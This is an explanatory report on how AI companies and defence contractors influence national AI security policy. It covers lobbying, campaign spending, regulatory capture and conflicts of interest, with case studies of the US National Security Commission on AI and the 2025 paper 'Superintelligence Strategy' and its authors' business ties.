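# How defence contractors and AI companies influence national AI security strategy

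## How a security proposal becomes business, and how to tell whether that matters

A national AI security strategy is a government's plan, or one proposed to it, for handling artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of defence, intelligence and protection from attack. It may cover what an army buys, which AI chips a country's firms may sell abroad, how to protect AI models in datacentres, and who may use AI to break into a rival's computers. Few governments can write one unaided, because private firms hold much of the knowledge. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the most capable general models. Defence contractors sell to defence ministries and intelligence agencies. They range from old arms makers like Lockheed Martin to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The two groups increasingly overlap. In spring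 2026, Google, OpenAI and others agreed to put their AI on the classified networks of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense), as the journalist Bernice Yeung reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

The people who know most about a danger often work for, own or invest in a firm that would earn money from the remedy. This is a conflict of interest, which means that someone giving public advice could gain or lose privately from the decision, whether or not this changes the advice. The advice may still be right, just as a door may be weak even if the person who says so is a locksmith. But to decide how much to discount the advice, a listener needs to know how firms get a hearing and exactly how a proposal would make them money.

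### How firms take part

Lobbying is the best documented route, at least in the United States, where lobbyists must file public reports on their clients and subjects. Clients pay partly for lobbyists' contacts in government. The law firm DLA Piper, which represents OpenAI, employs both the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus and Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). This movement between government and the companies it buys from or regulates is called the revolving door. People also move from companies into government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the defence AI firm Scale AI, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril.

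Some advisers stay at their firms while they advise the government. In summer 2026 the Pentagon appointed 15 members to its Defense Policy Board. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that they include Theo Wold of Palantir and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in defence startups. The Army has also sworn in technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, for an "Executive Innovation Corps".

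Firms also give money to candidates, or to super PACs, which are US campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. They respond to public consultations, as several AI companies did when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. They also fund university labs and think tanks. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that companies can support people who already sincerely hold views that suit them. This gives one side of the argument more staff without changing anyone's mind.

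### Four ways a proposal turns into money

The plainest is that a budget line becomes a contract. Purchasing rules matter here as much as the size of the budget. "Other Transaction" agreements let the Pentagon buy without following its standard contracting regulations, and Sankar urged a Senate subcommittee in 2023 to see them used more. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, worth 18 billion dollars that year, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. (Congress had widened their use in the 2016 defence act, well before Sankar's testimony, so Palantir was pushing at a door that already stood open.)

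A rule can also create a market for compliance. If a government ordered every datacentre that trains large models to meet a military standard of security, the private companies running them would have to buy hardware, hire guards and pay for audits. This spending would not appear in a defence budget, so anyone who looked only at government contracts would miss it.

A costly standard can also keep out smaller rivals. A testing requirement that a firm with a thousand engineers can easily meet may put a firm with twenty out of business. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), a law article that opposes new technology statutes in general, argues that rules written for one technology tend to entrench the firms that already dominate it. The expert interviews by Wei and colleagues give this less support than one might expect. Only three of the 17 touched on companies using AI policy against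 competitors, and one economist said that the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps smaller firms out. Another expert thought AI companies were not yet trying to do this because their products were not yet profitable, which was a better argument in early 2024 than it is now. A milder version of the claim is still plausible, which is that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing more.

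Finally, blocking a rule protects existing sales. In late 2025 lawmakers dropped proposed limits on AI chip sales to China from the annual defence bill, and around the same time Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, won the administration's approval to sell them there. No public money changed hands. This kind of benefit is hard to see, and harder to put a monetary value on, because it comes from something that did not happen.

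### Capture, inflated threats and honest belief

Regulatory capture occurs when public decisions come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry acquires regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made it famous. Stigler's main mechanism was the barrier to entry. The economist Luigi Zingales, in Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Who Will Regulate the Regulators*, calls the claim that all regulation works this way "a bit extreme".

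Later economists studied how firms exert this influence. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models with three tiers: a legislature, an agency that works for it, and a firm that the agency oversees. The firm knows things about its business that the agency can only partly discover and the legislature can hardly discover at all. If the agency's staff learn something awkward, the firm benefits if they keep quiet, and it can reward them for doing so, for example with a future job. The review also covers coercive pressure, influence over committees, and lobbying by supplying information. None of these methods requires a barrier to entry, and they work just as well for a firm that wants weak rules as for one that wants strict rules for others.

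Wei and colleagues count AI policy as captured only if the outcome is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Both conditions are hard to establish. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would not agree on which outcomes are bad. Wallach, reviewing a book on capture edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, reports the editors' complaint that most people who allege capture never establish a cause. Carpenter and Moss themselves describe capture as a matter of degree and say that the older, more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence behind them.

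Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence at the time supports. Neither motive nor hindsight settles whether a warning was inflated, since a warning may be well founded even if the attack never comes. In a widely read essay of October 2024, Sankar wrote that the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and that the cure was for the Pentagon to buy faster and with fewer rules, which would also suit Palantir as a seller. That interest is a good reason to ask for his evidence, but not to assume he has none. Evidence about security threats is unusually hard to get, because much of what a government knows about its rivals is secret. Companies can also have an incentive to play a danger down, as when a safety rule would reduce their sales.

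A self-serving proposal can have three different causes. The first is deliberate self-dealing, where the advocate knows the proposal is poor and wants the money. The second is sincere belief shaped by a trade. Someone who has spent ten years building drones will see problems that drones solve, and people who doubt the value of drones rarely start drone companies. The third is dependence, where officials follow a firm's account because they have no other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. One of Wei's interviewees described former officials, hired by a cryptocurrency exchange, who gave Congress useful information mixed with things that suited the company. The same interviewee compared arguing with a company over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

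Self-dealing, sincere enthusiasm and dependence on firms look much the same from outside, but they need different remedies. Rules on disclosure and recusal can deter self-dealers. They do little about sincere enthusiasts, who will readily disclose their stake and still believe in the proposal. The remedy for dependence is for governments to employ people who can check what firms tell them, as Wei and colleagues recommend.

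### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The channel of influence that came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions a government asks. One common tactic was to tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, industry's influence over academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Donations and gifts were described as important at the time in only four. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They feared weak rules,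 or none, far more than the strict rules in Stigler's theory, which shut out competitors.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tactics of regulatory capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Appeals to the national interest were among the most common justifications. The paper calls the situation an emergency, but its data are not enough to show that. It acknowledges that it did not measure the extent of capture, and its results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 found through a systematic search of Reuters. The two readers of each article also marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles before they conferred.

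*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies win by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else. The study covered 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations carried between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and the study found little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control of the information. However, trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at over three times the businesses' own rate, so some of industry's evidence reaches regulators through them. Citation counts also leave out private meetings, where the 2024 interviewees thought much of the influence took place.

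### The four tests

None of these studies can show whether a particular proposal succeeded because of someone's commercial interest. Judging a single case depends mostly on four questions.

1. Gain: could the advocate profit, by which route, and by how much?
2. Disclosure: did the advocate make the stake public?
3. Advice against interest: does the advocate also back measures that would cost it money?
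4. Support from people without a stake: do they want the same thing?

Almost anyone with real expertise in AI has something to gain, so a "yes" on the gain test is less informative than how much they would gain and by what route. A contract that would keep a startup in business might barely affect Google's revenue.

Disclosure lets others decide how much to discount a claim because of the speaker's financial interests. Yeung's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, carries an editor's note disclosing that she has joined a copyright settlement under which Anthropic will pay authors around 3,000 dollars a book. The sources of political money are often harder to trace. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, had more than 50 million dollars in April 2026, and federal election law did not require it to report its donors, according to Axios'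 *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given 20 million dollars.

That gift also shows why advice that seems to go against the adviser's interest needs careful reading. Anthropic is paying for a campaign that would put stricter rules on AI companies, itself included, which may hurt it financially. But if Anthropic already does most of what the rules would require, they would cost its rivals more, and the gift would fit the third of the money routes above, the costly standard. It is therefore useful to compare what the rules would cost the advocate with what they would cost its competitors. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Public positions can also change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once came to Washington to support broad AI regulation,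 but by early 2026, Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* treated that as a different era.

Support from people without a stake matters most of the four, because it helps show whether commercial interest is needed to explain a government's decision. If independent specialists, rival firms that would lose money and officials with no job offers in view all want the same rule, the government might well have adopted it even if the interested firm had said nothing. Such people are hard to find in a field where companies fund so much of the research. A stake can also be non-financial, such as a career built on one theory of the danger.

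A proposal can fail every one of these tests and still be right. But if it fails them, its advocate's word counts for less, and the case must rest on evidence that others can check.

### How much money there is

The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, added up the lobbying reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. It found that the three firms together spent about 7.5 million dollars in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about 37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, the year of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. These are still modest sums for the industry. Eleven large technology companies spent more than 105 million dollars on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Moore (2026) in *AI Boom on K Street*.

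*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report from the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 lobbyists reported working on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. One mention of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres in a filing was enough to be included, so a lobbyist who worked almost entirely on other issues counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Corporations and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring. Public Citizen takes a side in this debate. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal, it joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Anyone can check its figures against the public filings, but the number of lobbyists can't support its claim that they have "effectively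 throttled" federal regulation, because it doesn't show what effect they had.

Campaign spending now exceeds either of those lobbying totals for the AI specialists. AI super PACs spent 79 million dollars on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two dominant networks are Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future 25 million dollars, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First draws on Anthropic's side of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it a million dollars, while the company's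 own millions went to the related nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future also pledged 5 million dollars in the race for governor of Florida, and super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend 65 million on state contests over the cycle, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spend heavily on elections, although an advocate for AI safety rules told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the year's biggest fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than 8.1 million dollars against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about 15 million for him. Bores lost to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans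 whom either network had backed also lost. But election results are a poor measure of the money's influence, because they don't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of such spending. One of Wei's interviewees said that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

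Little of this money is labelled as concerning security. The best figures on security lobbying are those the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compiled for nine AI firms. Their spending on defence lobbying rose within a decade from about 650,000 dollars to 7.7 million. In the last fiscal year the Pentagon earmarked more than 5.8 billion dollars for their work. The 7.7 million comes to about 13 cents for every hundred dollars earmarked.

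This ratio is uncertain because the two figures may cover different years. The article gives the 7.7 million as the end point of a ten-year rise but doesn't name the year, and US fiscal years run from October to September while lobbying reports follow the calendar year. A one-year mismatch would change the ratio but still leave it well below one per cent.

The way the nine firms were selected is a bigger problem. Each had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a sizable stake in a firm that had, so a firm that lobbied hard and won nothing could not appear. Measuring the return on lobbying from this sample is like measuring the return on lottery tickets by looking only at winners.

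Large contracts could also lead to more lobbying, since a company that has one has more to protect and more to spend on protecting it. Or both sums may have grown because the products improved and the Pentagon wanted them. The ratio does explain why firms lobby. If, for illustration, they make a profit of 10 per cent on sales, lobbying that cost 7.7 million dollars would pay for itself by bringing in 77 million of extra business, about 1.3 per cent of the total. An effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect from outside. To show that lobbying won the money, a researcher would have to compare these nine firms with similar ones that bid for the same work but lobbied less, and see which firms got it.

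## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Elise Stefanik, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, proposed an independent commission on AI and national security. She wanted the United States to become "the global leader" in AI, according to FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the annual defence act, which President Trump signed that August, and set aside about $10 million for it. The act listed ethics among the subjects to study, but it also told the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance" American AI. Congress had therefore decided to advance American AI before any executive joined the commission, and the members' job was to say how to do it faster and what it would cost.

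### Who chose the executives

Cabinet departments picked three of the commission's 15 members, and the senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees picked the other 12. Inside Defense used congressional records to work out who chose each member. Six members came from technology companies or private venture capital.

| Member | Business tie | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google, adviser to its parent company, Alphabet | Mac Thornberry, Republican, House Armed Services |
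| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Devin Nunes, Republican, House Intelligence |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden, Republican, House Energy and Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft Research Labs | Adam Smith, Democrat, House Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI from January 2019 | The Pentagon |
| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist, on advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin | The Commerce Department |

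Schmidt, who already led a Pentagon advisory board, chaired the commission. His vice chairman, Robert Work, was a former deputy defense secretary. The other commissioners included academics, a NASA researcher and the head of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA.

The case for including executives was that the government had few other places to find people who had built AI systems. In 2019, 57 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the commission's final report. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called the shortage of skilled people the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit". The Pentagon also needed the companies' goodwill. Google, under pressure from its employees, had recently declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Rival companies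 could also monitor each other. Oracle and Amazon were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud programme when Catz and Jassy joined the commission, although both companies would gain if the Pentagon bought more cloud computing.

Executives could have advised the commission without having a vote on it. The commission heard more than 100 briefings in its first year, and a panel of academics and former officials could have called the same executives as witnesses. In 2019 C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* predicted that a commission with this membership would reach conclusions "agreeable to the existing technology sector".

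### The lawsuit over closed meetings

For more than a year, outsiders had little chance to test that prediction. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 without opening a meeting to the public or announcing one in the Federal Register. EPIC sued in September 2019 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to meet in public.

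The commission argued that it could not be subject to both laws at once. Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC a preliminary injunction in October. He ruled in December that the first law applied to the commission, and in June 2020 that the second did too. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available as it went along.

The commission then held public meetings before approving its final report on 1 March 2021. The records it released included emails from Schmidt, Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore. *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC (Winters, 2022), reports that the records also showed that Schmidt, the commission's chairman, had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form, but that the government withheld all of it. The public therefore still could not see what he owned.

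### What the commission asked for, and what Congress paid for

In its 756-page final report, the commission asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached 32 billion dollars in 2026, and to raise the Pentagon's AI research budget from about 1.5 billion to 8 billion dollars by 2025 (Peterson, 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*). Together these make 40 billion dollars a year, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". The commission also wanted perhaps 35 billion dollars for American chip factories, and a Pentagon that was "AI-ready" by 2025. Its main argument for urgency was China, which Schmidt and Work described as "an AI peer in many areas".

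Congress did the most on chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided 52 billion dollars for chip manufacturing, research and supply chains, plus a 25 per cent tax credit on manufacturers' investments. Chipmakers were the main companies in line for the money. Schmidt campaigned for the law in letters and newspaper articles. He said that the commission "played a big role" in getting an earlier version through the Senate, according to *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies. But advisers have their own reasons to claim credit, and Congress had already authorised the chip programmes before the commission's final report appeared. The programmes' backers were looking for money to run them, and a chip shortage had just hit carmakers. Congress might well have paid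 for the factories without the commission, although the commission had been publishing advice since 2019 and may have helped to build support.

The commission's influence is easier to trace in defence legislation. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee secured nearly a dozen amendments taken directly from its recommendations, including one on new ways of contracting, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. The final defence act for 2022 contained seven of the commission's priorities, according to With Honor, a group that had pushed for them. One section required the Pentagon to report what it was doing about the commission's recommendations and how much it was spending on each activity. Such provisions help firms that sell AI software to the military, though they do not direct money to any named company.

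Congress did not meet the commission's largest request, which was for 16 billion dollars in non-defence spending on AI research by the 2025 fiscal year. Actual spending that year was about 3.3 billion, or a fifth of the request, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. Congress paid for factories, which companies own, but left out most of the research money, much of which would have gone to universities and government laboratories. This is what one would expect if business influence decided the matter, but factories also bring visible jobs to particular districts, which gives legislators their own reason to prefer them.

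### What Schmidt owned while he was chairman

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. One was in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI in software for freight companies. Schmidt had disclosed his stake to the government, but its connection to his advisory work became public only that year, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) to the defense secretary. CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules or the law, according to a summary of the investigation by the technology site Fudzilla.

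The two findings are compatible because of how the ethics rules define a conflict of interest. Members of the commission were special government employees, who commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. A decision to give Beacon a contract would be such a matter. Advice that the country spend 40 billion dollars a year on AI research would usually not be one, because it affects a large and varied group of people. An adviser can therefore profit from broad advice without breaking the rules.

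Warren also cited reporting by the news site Protocol on Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture capital firm. The firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to 950 million dollars, and Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt was still chairman. The 950 million dollars is a ceiling, so Rebellion may have been paid less, and Warren offered no evidence that the commission's advice led to either award. She proposed a law requiring agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for members of advisory committees. A spokesperson for Schmidt told the Tech Transparency Project that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". He may well have done so, because the requirements did not include public disclosure.

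### The money in China

Schmidt also had a financial tie to China, the country he was warning about. In 2019 a foundation that he and his wife control put nearly 17 million dollars into a fund that passes money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Hillhouse had invested in the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu, and had led a funding round for Yitu, which makes facial recognition software for Chinese police. The commission's final report in 2021 described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" in a discussion of how democracies should compete with China.

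Critics suspect that Schmidt talked up the Chinese threat to benefit his AI investments. This is plausible for his American holdings, because Congress spends more on AI when it is worried about China. Taken alone, his Chinese investment through Hillhouse weakens the claim, because it would probably have lost value if Washington had responded to his warnings by restricting investment in Chinese technology or cutting Chinese companies off from American parts.

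Seventeen million dollars was too little to hedge much if Schmidt wanted to profit whichever country came out ahead. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* put his fortune at 19 billion dollars, so the investment equalled less than a tenth of one per cent of it. The money also belonged to a nonprofit foundation rather than to him. The investment raises a question about how seriously he took his own warnings, though he may not have known what a pooled fund held.

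Schmidt's trip to China in November 2019, two weeks after the commission's interim report, raises a more concrete ethical problem. In emails before the trip, a member of his private staff asked commission employees to help find people for him to meet "in a personal capacity", and a research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Federal rules bar special government employees from using subordinates' working time for private purposes. The emails do not show whom the employees suggested, if anyone. According to a Chinese university's summary of one meeting, Schmidt said that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and let it develop AI. This was softer than his language in Washington, although he and Work had mostly written about competition there too.

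### The think tank, the trade fair and the fund

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt rebuilt much of it as a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The foundation with the Hillhouse stake funds the project, which hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. It was still advising the government in July 2026, when it commented on new rules for federal grants in its *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule* (2026). As a private think tank, it does not have to open its meetings or release its emails, so EPIC's court victory does not apply to it.

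The project also runs the AI+ Expo, a free fair in Washington where companies meet officials and military officers. In June 2025 Lockheed Martin staged demonstrations there and OpenAI promoted a model it had installed at the Los Alamos laboratory, according to Goldman's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (2025). Schmidt, who by then had a drone company and had co-written a strategy paper on AI deterrence, gave a speech describing an army built around drones. He said many of the companies wanting to build it were at the fair, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's money to go into that industry".

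Of the members' later businesses, America's Frontier Fund most closely matches a commission recommendation. The commission had proposed an investment consortium modelled on In-Q-Tel to back young technology companies. In September 2021, before the commission closed, an executive at Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, incorporated the fund on the same model. Gilman Louie, a member of the commission and former head of In-Q-Tel, became its chief executive. A draft press release listed Schmidt among the fund's directors and "anchor funders", but the fund took the release down, and its website did not list him as a board member.

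America's Frontier Fund told regulators that it expected 100 million dollars in federal contracts by the end of 2023. The large public commitment that the Tech Transparency Project found was from the state of New Mexico, whose investment council approved 100 million dollars for a fund that America's Frontier Fund managed. A spokesperson said in 2023 that the organisation had neither applied for nor received CHIPS Act money.

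### Applying the four tests

Schmidt stood to gain from the commission's advice. He told the government about his interests, but neither he nor the government told the public, so the public cannot tell how much he stood to gain. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also stood to gain, mainly from the recommendation that the government "create markets for AI" by using more of it.

The general aim of spending more on AI and chips has the most support from people without a stake in it. Politicians of both parties wanted this before the final report came out, and commission members with no job at a technology company endorsed it. Several of those members ran universities or research institutes that could receive grants, so their support was less independent than it looks. The think tank CNAS praised the commission as "successful" (CNAS, 2021), but Work was based there when he joined the commission.

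Some of the advice went against the large companies' interests. The commission warned that too few organisations controlled AI development, and proposed public computing and data for researchers outside them. It also asked private firms to give a billion dollars to a nonprofit consortium for AI research and education. But the shared computing could bring business to cloud companies such as Amazon. EPIC had urged the commission to ask Congress for binding limits on how anyone may use AI, but the commission recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor instead. In December 2021 Schmidt argued for waiting "until something bad happens" before regulating, because China would not slow down.

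Congress's decision to pay for chip factories can be explained without commercial interest. Commercial interest is a more likely explanation for the lack of limits on AI, although Congress had asked the commission how to advance the technology and had included people who sold it among the commissioners.

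## The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" and its authors' businesses

Schmidt returned to the subject in March 2025, this time without a government commission. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out how the United States should handle superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies and campaigns on the risk of AI catastrophes. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models and also sells AI to the Pentagon. Schmidt had a business that makes military drones.

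Two of the three therefore had a business interest in the paper's advice that the armed forces buy more of what they were selling. But most of the paper is about how to stop any country, including the United States, from racing to superintelligence on its own. This was an unusual position for Schmidt and Wang, whom the newsletter Transformer described that week as "vocal China hawks" in its article *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?*

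### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals have good reason to stop any country that is close to building superintelligence, because that country could dominate all others if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Their options range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacentres, though the authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A government that expects rivals to stop its project gains little by starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

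"Superintelligence Strategy" says that the great powers are already in this position, and much of its advice is about keeping it from turning into a war. Governments would make clear which AI projects they regard as threatening and how they would respond. They would put datacentres far from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to escalate. They would also let rivals inspect AI projects, partly using AI systems that could look for forbidden work without revealing trade secrets. If all this held, countries could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

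Threatening sabotage does little to deter terrorists, who have no large AI project to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes measures against them borrowed from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling. Companies would guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, like classified intelligence, and would build safeguards against misuse into the models.

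The last part of the strategy is national competitiveness, which includes AI-enabled weapons and more domestic chip factories. The table lists the recommendations that would create work for companies. It omits the recommendations on legal rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and policies to soften the effects of automation, because these would bring contractors little business.

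| Recommendation | Firms that would earn money | Authors' known ties in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More cyber capability against rival AI projects | Cyber and surveillance contractors | None known |
| Datacentres far from cities | Builders and power suppliers, at AI companies' expense | Hendrycks advised xAI, which would have to pay |
| Inspections and AI-run verification | Firms that test models or make monitoring software | Wang: Scale AI was a testing partner of the US AI Safety Institute |
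| Chip licensing and location features | Makers of tracking technology, while chip sellers could lose exports | None known |
| Better information security and safeguards against misuse | Security firms and firms that test AI for weaknesses | Hendrycks had given up his shares in one such firm, Gray Swan, in 2024 |
| Military drones and other military AI | Drone makers and military software firms | Schmidt: drones. Wang: Scale AI's Pentagon work |
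| Domestic chip making | Chipmakers and their suppliers | None known |

"None known" is a weak statement for Schmidt, because he made many AI investments while he chaired the national commission, and some may well have been in companies that would benefit from the items in other rows.

Most of the direct ties are in the row on drones and military AI. The proposals on sabotage and inspections, which drew the most comment, would mostly bring money to other people's companies, though Scale might have found work testing models. Some of the advice would have cost firms close to the authors money. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building datacentres away from cities, for example, and xAI had put its main one in Memphis.

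### Wang and the Thunderforge contract

On 5 March 2025, as the paper came out, Scale AI announced in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that it had won the lead contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme. The programme uses AI agents to help commanders plan and run military operations, at first in the Indo-Pacific and European commands. Anduril and Microsoft joined as partners. Scale did not give a price, but Transformer cited reports of "multiple millions".

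The paper cannot have won Scale this contract, because the Pentagon had already chosen the company when the paper appeared. But the paper recommended AI-assisted command structures in the same week that Wang's company announced it would build one.

Scale later received much larger sums, through a Pentagon contract for $100 million in September 2025 and another for $500 million in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Scale AI wins $500m Pentagon contract* (2026). The head of its public-sector business said that the Pentagon was already "pushing the limits" of the earlier deal. This suggests that demand from military users drove the increase, although the executive had a commercial interest in saying so.

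In June 2025 Meta paid about 14.3 billion dollars for 49 per cent of Scale, and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work while keeping a seat on Scale's board. Meta named his new division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Three months earlier his co-authors had written, in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the United States should promise retaliation against rivals' destabilising projects, "especially those aiming for superintelligence". China's government could reasonably regard Meta's work as such a project.

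### Schmidt's drones

Schmidt's drone business has used several names. According to Magill (2026), in *Pentagon Backs AI Counter-Drone Startup with $500 Million Deal*, he started it in secret in 2023 as White Stork, then renamed it Project Eagle in 2024 and Perennial Autonomy in 2026. It has also used the name Swift Beat. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported that Swift Beat belongs to an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt, and Defence Blog's *Eric Schmidt’s drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany* treats Swift Beat and Perennial as one firm.

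In July 2025 Schmidt, as Swift Beat's chief executive, signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister. The company would supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, as a priority and at cost price, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025).

A sale at cost brings in no profit if the seller calculates the cost fairly, which counts against the idea that Schmidt was in the drone business only for the money. But the company still stood to gain, because the agreement provided for it to expand its production and Ukraine was the best place in the world to prove that a drone worked. When the Pentagon signed a contract with Perennial in May 2026, the company said the deal confirmed its technology's reliability in "the world's most actively contested environments", as quoted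 in Air Force Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026).

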